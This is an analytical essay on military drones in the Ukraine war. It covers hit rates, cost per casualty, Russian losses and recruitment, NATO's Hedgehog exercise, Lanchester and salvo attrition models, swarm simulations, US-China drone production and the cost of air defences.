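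Drivers far from the front are now also at risk. In May 2026 Russian officials and bloggers reported Ukrainian drones attacking vehicles more than 160 kilometres behind the front, on the road that supplies occupied Crimea. The occupation governor of Kherson restricted lorry traffic on part of the route. Neither Watling nor the Institute for the Study of War says how many pilots and drivers have been killed, so it is unclear what share of losses now occurs in the rear.

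### Drones per casualty

Most FPV drones still miss. According to CSIS, a think tank cited in *Engines of war*, 10 to 20 per cent of manually piloted drones hit their targets, compared with 70 to 80 per cent of those with terminal guidance. Azhnyuk gave very similar figures for one soldier, 20 and 71 per cent, and both sets may come from the same companies.

However, an officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment told Watling that his pilots would never switch on automatic lock while they still had a video picture, because it caused "a massive reduction in effectiveness" against most targets. The operators Watling interviewed thought it worked well on targets with a regular outline, such as antennas, air defence systems and other drones.

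The software may have improved in the following year, but the accounts also make different comparisons. Terminal guidance saves an attack that jamming would otherwise have ruined, yet it can still perform worse than a pilot with a clear picture. If that explains the difference, the gain of about 3.5 times implied by Azhnyuk's figures applies mainly where jamming is heavy, and an army that buys the software should expect a smaller gain on the rest of the front.

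The simplest estimate of drones per casualty comes from *Russia Is Losing In Ukraine. Three Numbers Explain Why* (Axe, 2026), which gives 25,000 Ukrainian drones and 2,000 Russian casualties a day. That is 12.5 drones per casualty if drones cause all the casualties. The table compares this estimate with other published figures, using Azhnyuk's price of $500 per drone. The two 2025 rows divide Ukraine's output of 4 million FPV drones evenly over the year and use Ukrainian counts of soldiers hit by drones, as reported by Forces News.

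| Basis | Drones per Russian casualty | Cost of the drones |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025: 333,000 drones, 33,019 soldiers hit | 10 | $5,000 |
| Late 2026: 25,000 drones and 2,000 casualties a day | 12.5 | $6,250 |
| The same, if drones cause 80 per cent of casualties | 15.6 | $7,800 |
| July 2025: 333,000 drones, 16,262 soldiers hit | 20 | $10,000 |
| Smith's 60,000 drones a day, 2,000 casualties | 30 | $15,000 |

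All the casualty counts come from the Ukrainian side. The drones also attack vehicles, guns, antennas and empty dugouts, so dividing the cost of all the drones by the number of human casualties overstates the cost per casualty. But the table also understates the cost by leaving out crews, reconnaissance drones and any fibre-optic cable, which can more than double the cost. A fair estimate is roughly $5,000 to $15,000 per casualty.

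Artillery probably costs a good deal more per casualty than drones. Azhnyuk puts the price of a shell at about $4,000. If Ukraine fires 3,500 shells a day and they cause a tenth of the 2,000 daily casualties, each casualty takes 17 or 18 shells and costs about $70,000, roughly ten times as much as with drones. Even this comparison understates artillery's value, since gunners fire many shells only to make the enemy take cover. Azhnyuk told Smith that an FPV drone is perhaps a thousand times more useful than artillery, but these figures don't come close to supporting that.

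Armour reduces the cost advantage of drones over tanks but does not eliminate it. Davis calculates that one Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 FPV drones, so even if only one drone in ten succeeds, drones have 13 times the effect for the same money. This treats a hit from a small drone as equal to a hit from a Javelin. Watling found that suitably modified armoured vehicles can take 10 to 15 FPV hits and still be repairable, and he met a platoon that had kept four captured tanks running for over a year while taking between two and twelve hits per operation. At one hit in ten, 15 hits take 150 drones, which cost $75,000, and the tank may be back in a few weeks. The drones still cost only 1.5 per cent of the $5 million that Azhnyuk gives for a new tank.

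### What a soldier costs

Russia's payments to recruits give a rough price for replacing a soldier. A 2024 presidential decree set the federal signing bonus at 400,000 roubles, and front-line pay then started at a little over 200,000 roubles a month. At about 85 roubles to the dollar, a soldier who lasted six months cost nearly $19,000 in bonus and pay. Regions added their own bonuses, and Moscow's was 1.9 million roubles, or about $22,000. A 2022 decree also promised 5 million roubles, about $59,000, to the family of each soldier killed. UNITED24 Media reports that bonuses have since declined, so these sums are only a rough guide.

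Many wounded soldiers return to the front, so a fair comparison counts deaths separately. With 1.3 wounded for every death, 12.5 drones per casualty works out to about 29 drones per death, which cost $14,400. The Russian state would owe about $78,000 for the same soldier, counting his bonus, six months' pay and compensation but not any regional bonus. Killing a soldier with drones therefore costs perhaps a fifth of what the soldier costs Russia.

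That is a clear advantage, but it is far smaller than the gap between a $500 drone and a $5 million tank suggests. It also leaves out the Ukrainians who die holding the front line, without whom the drones would have less to defend. Smith writes that Russia has recently lost up to five soldiers for each Ukrainian, but Ukraine has a smaller population to draw on.

### Russian losses and recruitment

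For most of the war Russia could recruit about as fast as it lost soldiers. The Institute for the Study of War reports that casualties have exceeded recruitment since December 2025. The German economist Janis Kluge estimates from Russian budget data that Russia signed 34,000 new recruitment contracts in October 2026, down from 41,000 two years earlier. Ukraine's two totals for Russian casualties that month, 41,000 and 54,000, were each the highest of the war.

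The Russian army may not have shrunk by 7,000 to 20,000 soldiers in October, because some of the wounded return to duty. If 43 per cent of the 41,000 confirmed casualties died, Russia lost about 18,000 dead, well below the number of new contracts. The army would have shrunk only if at least 70 per cent of the 23,000 wounded never returned. UNITED24 Media gives a much higher death rate of 60 to 70 per cent. Applied to the General Staff's casualty total, that rate gives 32,000 to 38,000 dead, roughly equal to the number of new recruits, before counting anyone too badly hurt to return. The trend is bad for Russia on any of these assumptions, but the size of the shortfall is very uncertain.

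The Rosstat leak gives some reason to take the Ukrainian totals seriously. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) describes how its journalists, working with Meduza, cleaned 29.7 million entries down to 11.7 million separate deaths and checked them against a named list of the dead, the probate registry and court rulings. They found at least 490,000 military deaths registered by the end of September 2026. Adding deaths not yet registered, mostly of missing soldiers, brought the estimate to around 700,000.

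Meduza's *A leak from Russia’s federal statistics agency made it possible to estimate* (2026) explains that other outlets made lower estimates from the same files. Novaya Gazeta Europe estimated 670,000, and iStories 611,000, leaving out everyone a court had declared dead. The outlets' counts of registered deaths differ little. The rest of each estimate depends on a model of how long registration takes.

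Ukraine's General Staff claims more than 1.6 million Russian casualties in all. With 600,000 to 700,000 dead, and at least as many wounded, that total can't be greatly exaggerated. Close to half of the casualties are deaths, but the share of all Russian soldiers sent to Ukraine who die there must be lower, since some come home unhurt. UNITED24 Media is wrong to conclude from these numbers that about half of the soldiers sent die there.

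Drones are not the only reason for Russia's record losses, which reached a new daily high of 2,980 soldiers on 8 November 2026, by Ukraine's count. Rushton (2026), in *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again*, reports the view of Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps that rigid orders are partly to blame, because Moscow wanted visible gains during peace talks and junior commanders with deadlines cannot call off failing attacks. A Ukrainian drone crew will inflict more casualties per drone against an army that keeps sending people into the open than against a more careful one.

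Russian casualties fell to 418,000 in 2025 as Russia switched to small groups of soldiers, while it took about a third more territory than in 2024, according to Euromaidan Press. The outlet projected a further fall to around 360,000 in 2026, but by late November the General Staff's count for the year had already passed 430,000.

### The Hedgehog exercise

Hedgehog 2025, a military exercise held in Estonia in May 2025, is the best-known evidence about what drones would do to a Western army. It involved more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries, along with Ukrainian drone specialists, some of them temporarily brought from the front. In one scenario, a battle group of several thousand, including a British brigade and an Estonian division, had to attack. About ten Ukrainians, playing part of the enemy force, mock-destroyed 17 armoured vehicles.

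The account Smith quotes in Noahpinion comes from a February 2026 press report and relies heavily on participants. One participant on the enemy side said the NATO troops had been "just walking around", with tents and vehicles parked in plain view. Aivar Hanniotti, who has since gone to work on uncrewed systems in the private sector, said the enemy side had eliminated two battalions in a day and that NATO never found the enemy drone teams.

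Nobody fires live weapons at people in an exercise, so the result depends on the rules for what counts as a kill. If one hit was enough to remove an armoured vehicle, the rules were generous, because Watling found that such vehicles can take many hits. The team made 47 strikes in about half a day. If each flight took half an hour, ten pilots flying continuously for 12 hours could make 240 flights, so at least one flight in five must have succeeded. If they worked as five crews of two, at least two in five must have succeeded, which is far above the usual hit rate for manually piloted drones in combat. Shorter flights or simulated strikes by other weapons might explain some of this, but careless opponents probably explain a lot.

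Hedgehog shows how unprepared those units were, but it is poor evidence of how a NATO army would do after a month of war, because by then the survivors would have stopped putting up tents in fields. Russian and Ukrainian soldiers learned the same lesson, which made them much harder to kill or wound, though drones still cause most of their casualties.

### Have drones revolutionised ground combat?

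Smith thinks the age of the human infantryman is ending. Some soldiers and researchers think this badly overstates what drones have done, and much of their evidence also comes from the front in Ukraine.

Bad weather grounds many drones. Watling reports that FPV drones do not work in it, while artillery aimed at known positions is as effective as ever. Both armies plan around this. Ukrainian assault units prefer to start in poor weather or at thermal crossover, when people and the ground are at similar temperatures and are hard to tell apart on thermal cameras. But the drones return when the weather clears, and troops who have advanced still have to be supplied.

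Artillery still does work that small drones can't. A laser-guided shell carries enough explosive to collapse a dugout with a drone crew inside, and jamming does not affect it. A drone carrying as much explosive would have to be larger, which would make it more expensive and easier to intercept. Russia also launched 10,500 glide bombs in March, according to Army Technology.

Senior officers in Ukrainian drone regiments told Watling that Ukraine uses FPV drones very inefficiently because it lacks other weapons. If so, drones' 80 per cent share of casualties partly reflects a shortage of shells, and does not prove that drones were the best weapon. In Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles*, Justin Bronk of RUSI warns Western armies against copying Ukraine's reliance on drones. Ukraine's shortage is a strong argument against rebuilding a well-equipped army around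 FPV drones, but a less convincing explanation of drone use across the whole war, because Russia has several times as many shells as Ukraine and has adopted the same drone tactics.

The best Ukrainian units take a sector in five to ten days. They cut off its supplies with drones and mines, wear down the defenders, and then send in infantry with armoured vehicles, covered by artillery fire and jamming. Two commanders who developed this method told Watling that units using it lose 5 to 10 per cent of their force in successful attacks, compared with up to 50 per cent in failed attacks without it. Two commanders are a tiny sample, and they were judging their own work. But the Institute for the Study of War also found Ukrainian armour back in action in 2026, including vehicles that got 19 kilometres behind previously observed Russian positions in March. Armour can evidently still cross the kill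 zone if the attacker first temporarily suppresses the enemy's drones.

Eric Wesley, a retired American lieutenant general, makes the broadest objection in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He compares the drone to the machine gun of 1914, which made attacks across open ground suicidal until the tank restored movement. In his view, drones have made manoeuvre harder but no less necessary, and whatever restores it will decide the next war. Wesley advises a counterdrone company, so he has an interest in that prediction.

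Wesley may well be right that the drone's dominance is temporary, but an army that has to fight before the remedy arrives still needs drones. The machine gun's dominance was temporary too, yet it shaped how every army on the Western Front fought for years, and the tank that helped to break the deadlock also had to be built in a factory.

Mandle argues that drones have had no effect on strategic outcomes, because they gave Ukraine no decisive advantage and Russia soon had its own. Mandle expected that Russia's larger army could outlast Ukraine and that talks in 2025 would probably end in a Russian victory with heavy losses. That has not happened, and Russia's advance slowed from 13.2 square kilometres a day in 2025 to 2.9 a day in the first four months of 2026, not counting areas its soldiers had only infiltrated. Axe reports that Russia's net gain since August was at most six square miles,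 and that another group of analysts thinks Russia lost a hundred.

Drones may explain why neither side has broken through. According to Re: Russia, Valery Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, says drones' control of the low sky is the main cause of the stalemate, because any force that gathers for an attack is bound to be seen. A stalemate has strategic value for a country whose aim is to avoid conquest.

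It is harder to say how much of this came from having more drones. Euromaidan Press reported that in mid-2026 General Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, claimed that Ukraine had 1.5 times as many FPV drones as Russia. But he also said that since January Ukraine had recruited 12,500 more people into its drone units than Russia had. In the same months, SpaceX cut off Russian users of its Starlink satellite internet, and Ukraine's planning and long-range strikes improved. The Institute for the Study of War says no single cause explains Ukraine's success. Toggweiler and Schutter (2026), in *Russlands Blutwalze dreht sich an Ort und Stelle*, still expect a hard winter for Ukraine despite Russia's record losses and marginal gains.

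### Holding ground

Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that drones alone can't take or hold territory. Smith accepts that Ukraine still needs people in dugouts, and Watling calls infantry the core of Ukraine's effective fighting forces. Ukraine had more drones in 2025 than ever before, but it was short of infantry, so small groups of Russian soldiers walked through the gaps between its positions.

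Ground robots are the most likely substitute for some of those people. Ukrainian forces carried out 12,500 robot missions in May 2026, according to Euromaidan Press. That is about 400 a day, or one daily mission for every three kilometres of a 1,200-kilometre front. This is enough to be a real supply service, but still far fewer than the 25,000 flying drones a day.

Ground robots mostly carry supplies forward and bring the wounded back, two of the most dangerous jobs in the kill zone. Each moving robot still needs a driver, but the driver works remotely, often from far behind the front. Drivers can sit much further from danger than drone pilots because a delay in the video matters less. A two-second delay would probably make an FPV pilot crash, but a robot moving at 12 to 15 kilometres an hour travels only seven or eight metres in that time.

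Ukrainian units use robots with guns to pin down defenders before an assault, a job that would expose a human gunner to return fire. Smith says that armies can sometimes carry out an assault with nobody on the front line. But in the method Watling describes, infantry still clear the position with grenades. Fresh troops then dig new positions nearby, using building materials brought by robots and drones. Robots have mainly reduced the number of people who have to carry things to the front.

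A robot replacing the people in the dugouts would have to keep watch for weeks and notice two soldiers crawling past under a thermal sheet at night. A remote operator could spot them, but somebody would have to watch the camera of every robot on the line all night. Software that could reliably tell an infiltrator from a stray dog or a soldier returning from the next dugout might save more infantry than another million FPV drones.

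## When numbers outweigh quality: the mathematics of attrition

Premise 3 is that numbers count for more than quality in a long fight. Whether better software is worth more than another million drones depends on how losses build up during the fight. Naval officers and engineers worked out equations for these losses more than a century ago, and the answer depends heavily on whether a weapon survives its attack and can fight again.

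### Lanchester's square law

The best-known attrition equations are named after Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who worked on them during the First World War. *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (Hughes, 1992) traces the same result to J. V. Chase, an American naval lieutenant who derived it in 1902 in a paper that stayed secret until 1972.

Suppose a red force and a green force can all see and shoot at each other, and every unit picks a new target as soon as it has destroyed the last one. Each side then loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still shooting. If there are R red units and G green ones, and each destroys r or g enemies per day, then

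dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and gives rR dR = gG dG. Integrating both sides gives

rR² − gG² = constant

If this quantity is positive at the start, it stays positive, so green runs out of units first. Red's fighting strength is therefore rR², its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force does more damage and also loses a smaller share of itself to each enemy shot.

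*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) describes a battle in which red has twice as many units as green, but each green unit is three times as effective. A side's strength is the effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number, so red's strength is 4 against green's 3, and 2,000 reds beat 1,000 greens with 1,000 left. But if green can fight the reds in two separate groups of 1,000, it beats the first with 816 units left and the second with 577 left. The larger side benefits from the squaring of its full numbers only if its whole force can fight at once.

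### Adding factories

These equations describe a battle with no reinforcements. The simplest way to turn them into a war between factories is to add each side's daily output:

dA/dt = p − bB

dB/dt = q − aA

*A* and *B* are now the two sides' stocks of working drones, and *p* and *q* are the numbers they build per day. Each of *A*'s drones destroys *a* enemy drones per day, and each of *B*'s destroys *b*.

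The stocks hold steady only if each side destroys exactly what the other builds, which happens when A = q/a and B = p/b. That balance is unstable, like a pencil standing on its point. The quantity

√a·A − √b·B + p/√b − q/√a

grows exponentially in whichever direction it starts, and side A wins if it starts above zero. If neither side has any drones at first, the condition for A to win is

p√a > q√b

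Output now replaces numbers in the square law, so a side with a third of the enemy's output needs drones nine times as effective to break even. Drones that destroy targets three times as fast and are three times as hard to destroy would meet that requirement, but they would still be very difficult to engineer.

Suppose side A builds 3,000 drones a day and side B builds 1,000, and each drone destroys one enemy drone every hundred days. B's stock peaks at about 17,000 after five weeks and reaches zero on day 69. From then on, A destroys B's new drones as fast as they arrive. If A's output is only 10 per cent higher than B's, B's stock takes about 300 days to reach zero, so a small advantage in production helps only a side that can wait that long.

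With starting stocks A₀ and B₀, the condition becomes

√a(A₀ + pT) > √b(B₀ + qT), where T = 1/√(ab)

T is the number of days of output that count alongside the starting stock. It gets smaller as drones get better at destroying each other. The table shows how large a head start B needs to cancel A's threefold advantage in output when the drones are equally good.

| Enemy drones each drone destroys per day | T | Extra starting stock B needs | Time B takes to build it |
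|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 days | 2 million | 2,000 days |
| 0.01 | 100 days | 200,000 | 200 days |
| 0.1 | 10 days | 20,000 | 20 days |

If drones destroy each other quickly, a country with small factories can make up for its lower output by starting production three weeks early. If drones destroy each other slowly, it would need a head start of more than five years, during which its rival would have to build nothing. The model therefore supports premise 3 for slow wars, but in fast wars the number of drones each side has on the first day can matter more than its factories.

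The model also lets a stock grow without limit. The lecture notes *War Duration* describe a 1999 version by Bellany in which each force has a ceiling and resupply slows as the force approaches it. Near the ceiling, factories can do little more than replace losses. The operator limit is one such ceiling, because drones that the crews cannot fly add nothing to A or B in the equations.

### Drones that fly only once

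The factory model suits drones that survive and fight again, such as bombers that return to base or armed drones that shoot at other drones. Most FPV drones fly only once, so the rule for them is much simpler:

hits = drones launched × hit rate

This rule is linear, so a side with a third of the output needs three times the hit rate to keep up. Terminal guidance may provide that where jamming is heavy. Quality therefore matters more among expendable drones than Lanchester's square law suggests.

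Small Wars Journal's *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) applies this rule to the choice NATO armies face between FPV quadcopters and loitering munitions, which are purpose-built military attack drones. It prices the quadcopters at about $1,200 each and the loitering munitions at about $41,000. The model calculates each weapon's success rate by multiplying the chances that it works, survives the defences, hits and does enough damage. Against armoured vehicles with no defences against drones, half of the FPV drones and about 80 per cent of the loitering munitions succeed. Against a well-defended enemy, the rates fall to 19 and 47 per cent.

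The article then considers a pessimistic case in which 14 per cent of FPV drones and 44 per cent of loitering munitions succeed. To put 450 defended vehicles out of action, the army would need about 3,200 FPV drones, costing $3.8 million, or about 1,000 loitering munitions, costing $42 million, roughly eleven times as much.

All the input values are the author's estimates, and they may be too favorable to the FPV drone. Ukrainian special operators showed the author data in which stopping one of Russia's heavily modified assault vehicles took 10 to 15 FPV drones. At 12.5 drones per vehicle, the total cost rises to $6.8 million. That is still only about a sixth of the cost of the loitering munitions, which would presumably also be less effective against these vehicles than estimated.

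Small Wars Journal nevertheless concludes that cheap drones are a poor choice for some forces, because troops must carry three times as many to the front and fly them one at a time. An army with roads and warehouses behind it can manage this, but it is much harder for a battalion of marines on a remote island, where every crate arrives by sea or air under threat of attack. Numbers made up for quality in Ukraine partly because both armies could keep driving drones to the front.

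### Salvos and thresholds

Neither model so far gives the target any way to shoot down what is coming. Hughes, a US Navy captain and researcher, needed one that did, because modern warships fire missiles in salvos and shoot down the enemy's. His basic equation for the ships that side B loses to one salvo is

ΔB = (αA − b₃B) / b₁

Side A has A ships that fire α well-aimed missiles each. Side B has B ships, each of which can stop b₃ missiles and stays in action until b₁ missiles have hit it. The top line is the number of missiles that get through.

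Suppose 100 targets can each stop three drones and are each destroyed by a single hit. An attack by 300 well-aimed drones destroys nothing, because the defence stops every one, but 400 destroy all the targets. In this range, an attacker that builds a third more drones goes from destroying no targets to destroying all of them.

The cliff depends on Hughes's stated assumption that no attacker gets through until the defence is saturated. A gun that needs a few seconds per target may behave roughly like that. A defence that stops three in four attackers, however many arrive, gives a very different result, as the last column shows.

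| Attackers, spread evenly over 100 targets | Destroyed if each target stops exactly three | Destroyed if the defence stops three in four |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 44 |
| 300 | 0 | 58 |
| 350 | 50 | 63 |
| 400 | 100 | 68 |
| 800 | 100 | 90 |

A leaky defence has no threshold, and each extra drone achieves a little less than the one before. Real defences probably combine a threshold with some leaks, so the attacker's gains should rise steeply around some number of drones and level off as more are added.

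Hughes also assumes that the attackers spread themselves evenly, which he notes may be a mistake. If each target can defend only itself, 300 attackers sent in groups of four would destroy 75 targets. So 300 coordinated drones could achieve as much as 375 uncoordinated ones. This advantage disappears if the targets protect one another.

His general conclusion about numbers is close to Chase's. If one fleet has twice as many ships, each ship in the smaller fleet needs twice the striking power, defensive power and ability to absorb hits to reach parity. He found no other attribute that gave as consistent an advantage as numbers.

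But salvos also favor the side that strikes first. In the carrier battles of 1942, one carrier's aircraft could put roughly one enemy carrier out of action. Suppose three carriers meet two. If the three find the enemy first, they lose nothing. If the two strike first, only one enemy carrier remains, and it can't win. If both sides strike together, the larger fleet wins but loses two of its three ships, whereas under Lanchester's model of continuous gunfire it would have lost less than one. A side with more drones can likewise lose its advantage if the enemy can find and destroy them before they take off.

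### Swarm against swarm

No war has yet included a battle between two large autonomous swarms, so the evidence comes from simulation. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated 50 to 100 attackers flying at a valuable target and 30 to 400 defenders taking off to meet them. Every drone carried a weapon that worked better at short distances and fired at its nearest enemy. The attackers steered around the defenders, while the defenders flew straight at the middle of the attacking swarm. The team varied the number of drones, their rates of fire and their weapon ranges, and averaged the results from five random starting positions for each combination.

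In one run, 40 attackers met 40 defenders with identical weapons, and the attackers' only advantage was how they steered. They spread out and flew around the defenders, who had to chase them from behind. The attackers destroyed every defender and then the target.

Across all the simulation runs, the number of defenders needed rose in direct proportion to the number of attackers. It also rose with the ratio of the attackers' rate of fire to the defenders', but only to the power of about 0.6, so doubling the defenders' rate of fire cut the number needed by about a third. These results are close to Lanchester's square law, an equation from 1902 that gives a power of 0.5 and a cut of 29 per cent, even though the simulation included manoeuvre, crowding and chasing.

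Weapon range sometimes mattered more than rate of fire. Clark and colleagues describe a planner who faces 50 attackers and can buy one of two kinds of defender. The first fires twice as fast as the attackers but reaches only two-thirds as far, while the second matches them in both. By their formula, the planner needs about 99 of the first kind or 83 of the second, and so should choose the longer-range drones unless each costs over 20 per cent more.

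Below a certain weapon range, adding defenders barely helped. The attacking swarm behaved as if it were 10 to 100 times larger, though another passage in the paper gives 100 to 1,000 times. This is probably because the attackers kept their distance, so defenders with short-range weapons rarely got a shot. The paper gives no general cutoff because the team never varied how widely the attackers steered around the defenders. But if the effect is real, there is a minimum quality below which a country can't compensate by building more drones.

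A second study, *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026), simulated 50 attackers against 1 to 70 defenders to find the smallest number of defenders that reliably saved the target. That number depended on which of three mathematical descriptions of losses the researchers used, and the simplest let the defenders exploit a physically impossible effect. Neither study checked its results against real drones, so the general pattern is more reliable than any particular number.

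### What the models leave out

Lanchester's law describes real battles poorly. Analysts have fitted it to Iwo Jima, Kursk, the Ardennes and the current war in Ukraine, but *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) points out that its fixed outcomes clash with the unpredictability of war. The Dupuy Institute, which analyses data on past battles, found that the relationship between force ratios and losses hardly differed between 1600–1900 and 1904–1991. If modern firepower had made the square law apply, as Lanchester thought, the relationship should have changed.

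MacKay reports that the analyst Dean Hartley fitted a more flexible rule to a range of battles. Under this rule, fighting strength rises with numbers only to the power of 0.7, so doubling the size of a force helps less than doubling its effectiveness. The next table compares this rule with the others by showing how many times better the smaller side's weapons must be to break even.

| Rule | Half the numbers | A third | A tenth |
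|---|---|---|---|
| Square law | 4 | 9 | 100 |
| Swarm simulation (rate of fire only) | 3.2 | 6.2 | 46 |
| Drones that fly once | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Hartley's fit to past battles | 1.6 | 2.2 | 5 |

The spread is very wide, and premise 3 is true in the first two rows and false in the last. Hughes has a good explanation for the failure on land. Defenders there use terrain and prepared positions, and much of the value of firepower is in keeping the enemy from moving, which casualty counts don't measure. Ships can't dig in, and drones fighting other drones in open sky are more like ships, so the square law may describe them better than it describes drones hunting soldiers in dugouts.

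The square law also assumes an unlimited supply of visible targets. If Russian commanders expose 2,500 soldiers on a given day, no number of Ukrainian drones can cause 4,000 casualties that day. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (Kearney and Martin, 2019) includes a version in which firepower levels off as a force grows. Once both forces are well past that point, strength is numbers times effectiveness, rather than numbers squared times effectiveness. The surplus units still have some value as a reserve to replace losses.

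Hiding and spreading out further reduce the advantage of numbers. MacKay shows that when artillery fires blindly into an area, its effect falls in proportion to the area over which the enemy has dispersed. A drone can aim once it has found somebody, but finding a few people in a large wood takes longer than finding a company in a field. If one side can aim while the other fires blindly, the aiming side's strength rises only in proportion to its numbers, because the more units it packs into an area, the more of the enemy's blind shots hit.

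In Kearney and Martin's model, chance matters less as forces grow. Twelve fighters beat 10 equally good ones 77 per cent of the time, but with 120 against 100, their approximation gives the larger side about a 99 per cent chance of winning. Mass production should therefore help the larger producer, but only if its drones fail independently. A fault in shared software, or a jammer that defeats one model of radio, can stop thousands of identical drones at once.

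The equations also hold effectiveness constant, but in Ukraine it never stays constant for long. Davis writes that both sides have often adapted to each other's innovations in less than 12 weeks. Suppose one side launches 3,000 drones a day and the other 1,000, and both hit 20 per cent of the time. If the smaller side finds a countermeasure that cuts the enemy's hit rate to 5 per cent, the larger side's daily hits fall from 600 to 150, below the smaller side's 200. A software update might restore the old rate overnight. If the fix is a new radio or camera, the larger side has to change its production lines and refit every drone in storage, which is more work the more drones it has.

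### Where massing helps and where it kills

Davis thinks Lanchester and Hughes are each right about different parts of the same battlefield. In what he calls the "zone of contestation", where each side's drones can find and hit the other, drones behave like salvos. Hughes's equations favour dispersal there, because a large group of soldiers attracts more drones than it can stop. Davis calculates that one operator can send six drones, one after another, at an approaching tank before the tank's gun is in range.

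To take a position, the attacker must first blind or suppress the enemy's drones, creating what he calls a "zone of opportunity". Inside it Lanchester's rule applies again, and the attacker should gather as many troops as possible and move quickly. After a successful assault, an infantry company has to scatter almost at once, because it is likely to suffer disaster if it is still together when the enemy's drones return.

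This fits the Ukrainian method of cutting off a sector and wearing it down before infantry and armour go in. Crews scattered over a whole district can put a thousand drones in the air, so the larger producer can concentrate its firepower without concentrating its people. In the contested zone, that is an advantage over an army that has to bring its guns and tanks together. But the drones still need storage and transport, and a warehouse holding 50,000 of them is the kind of concentrated target that is vulnerable under Hughes's equations.

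Davis wants armies to adapt their tactics and purchasing to this battlefield, and he worries about what happens if China decides to mass-produce drones. But his account doesn't establish that the larger producer wins. The side that first suppresses the other's drones can mass its troops, and it might suppress them through better jamming or scouting rather than by building more drones.

### American quality against Chinese quantity

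Thomas Kwa argued for numbers in an online debate about whether the United States could rely on better drones against a China that makes more of them. Those who favoured quality pointed out that American companies lead in high-end military drones, and thought the country could also afford large numbers of drones. Its defence budget of about $1 trillion a year could in principle buy 100 million drones at $10,000 each, or 10 million at $100,000. One participant suspected that adding more drones beyond that would make little difference.

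Kwa saw no obvious reason for the returns to adding more drones to diminish, since drones can attack almost anything, including other drones. He also doubted that drones could differ much in quality. Range and payload depend mostly on physics and on batteries and propellers that everyone can buy. He accepted that speed, accuracy, AI and resistance to jamming could differ, and might matter more as defences improve. But he noted that Russia had begun making propellers from wood instead of carbon fibre, which suggests that an army at war would rather have more drones than slightly better ones.

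Price was the strongest argument against the American position. Participants put the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, at around $100,000. Taiwan's purchase of 291 newer long-range drones for $300 million works out to about $1 million each, although the package may have included more than the drones. A tenth of the defence budget would buy a million drones at $100,000, or 200 million at Azhnyuk's price of $500. Under the rule for drones that fly once, each American drone would have to do 200 times as much damage to give equal value. A better hit rate could provide at most a fivefold gain over a cheap drone that hits 20 per cent of the time.

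The two sides also disagreed about whether America could change. One participant gave a 65 per cent chance that America's stronger market economy would produce a lasting lead in drone manufacturing if the government spent heavily. Others answered that China's car and drone companies show it has working markets, and that money can't quickly remove shortages of parts and production lines. One of these sceptics expected that China could saturate defences and America could not, even if American drones were ten times better. Another admitted wrongly expecting TSMC's chip factory in Arizona to go badly.

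At present prices, the case for quantity is stronger, at least for short-range attacks on land. The case for quality depends on missions that one good drone can do and ten cheap ones can't. For example, drones with a range of 40 kilometres can't reach a ship 200 kilometres away, however many there are. In Clark and colleagues' simulation, extra defenders could hardly make up for weapons whose range was too short.

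A high price and an advanced design don't guarantee that a drone will perform well in combat. American start-ups sent drones to Ukraine early in the war, and many lost their signal under jamming, fell out of the sky or never took off. At least one of the companies has since built a new model based on feedback from Ukrainian soldiers. China has far more practice than the United States at making drones cheaply, but neither country has had to keep its own drones working against an enemy that changes its jamming every few weeks.

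## What it costs to stop drones

Premise 4 is that drone attacks remain worthwhile despite defences, given how many drones the defences stop and how much stopping them costs. Analysts usually test this with the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attack cost. A ratio above 1 means the defender spends more than the attacker. In the standard example, a defender fires a Patriot missile, which costs about $4 million, at an Iranian Shahed-136, which Korte (2026) prices at roughly $50,000, giving a ratio of about 80.

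### Working out the ratio

Weapons miss, so the price of one shot understates the cost of a kill. If the defender keeps firing until the drone is down, then on average

cost per drone stopped = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

The table applies this to a $50,000 Shahed. The interceptor drone figures come from CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, which gives a price of $2,000 to $4,000 and a success rate of over 60 per cent in Ukraine. The laser is the $3 million model Azhnyuk described. The Patriot's success rate and both figures for the gun are assumptions.

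| Weapon | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Cost per drone stopped | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | 90% | $4.4 million | 89 |
| Laser that stops 60 drones in its lifetime | – | – | $50,000 | 1 |
| Anti-aircraft gun | $5,000 of ammunition | 50% | $10,000 | 0.2 |
| Interceptor drone | $3,000 | 60% | $5,000 | 0.1 |
| Laser that stops 600 drones in its lifetime | – | – | $5,000 | 0.1 |

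The choice of weapon changes the cost ratio by a factor of almost 900. A defender can afford to send several interceptor drones at once. If each one hits or misses independently of the others, five have a 99 per cent chance of stopping a Shahed and together cost $15,000, less than a third of the Shahed's price.

Decoys make the ratio worse for the defender. About 40 per cent of the drones Russia launched in late 2025 were decoys, meant mainly to distract the defenders and use up their ammunition. If a decoy costs $10,000, the ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.5 for an interceptor drone and to more than 400 for a Patriot.

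A very good cost ratio doesn't guarantee a good defence, because it counts only the cost of the weapons and leaves out what happens when they fail. A shotgun cartridge costs about a dollar and an FPV drone $500, so a soldier who fires ten cartridges per kill has a ratio of 0.02. Azhnyuk calls the shotgun the main weapon soldiers use against FPV drones, and told Noahpinion about a Russian who shot down seven before Ukrainian pilots hit him. But he expects an average soldier to die, because missing one drone is enough to get him killed.

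### Why defenders pay a bad ratio

A defender deciding whether to fire should compare the cost of the shot with the damage it is likely to prevent. Firing is worthwhile if

cost of the shot < chance it stops the drone × chance the drone would otherwise hit × damage from a hit

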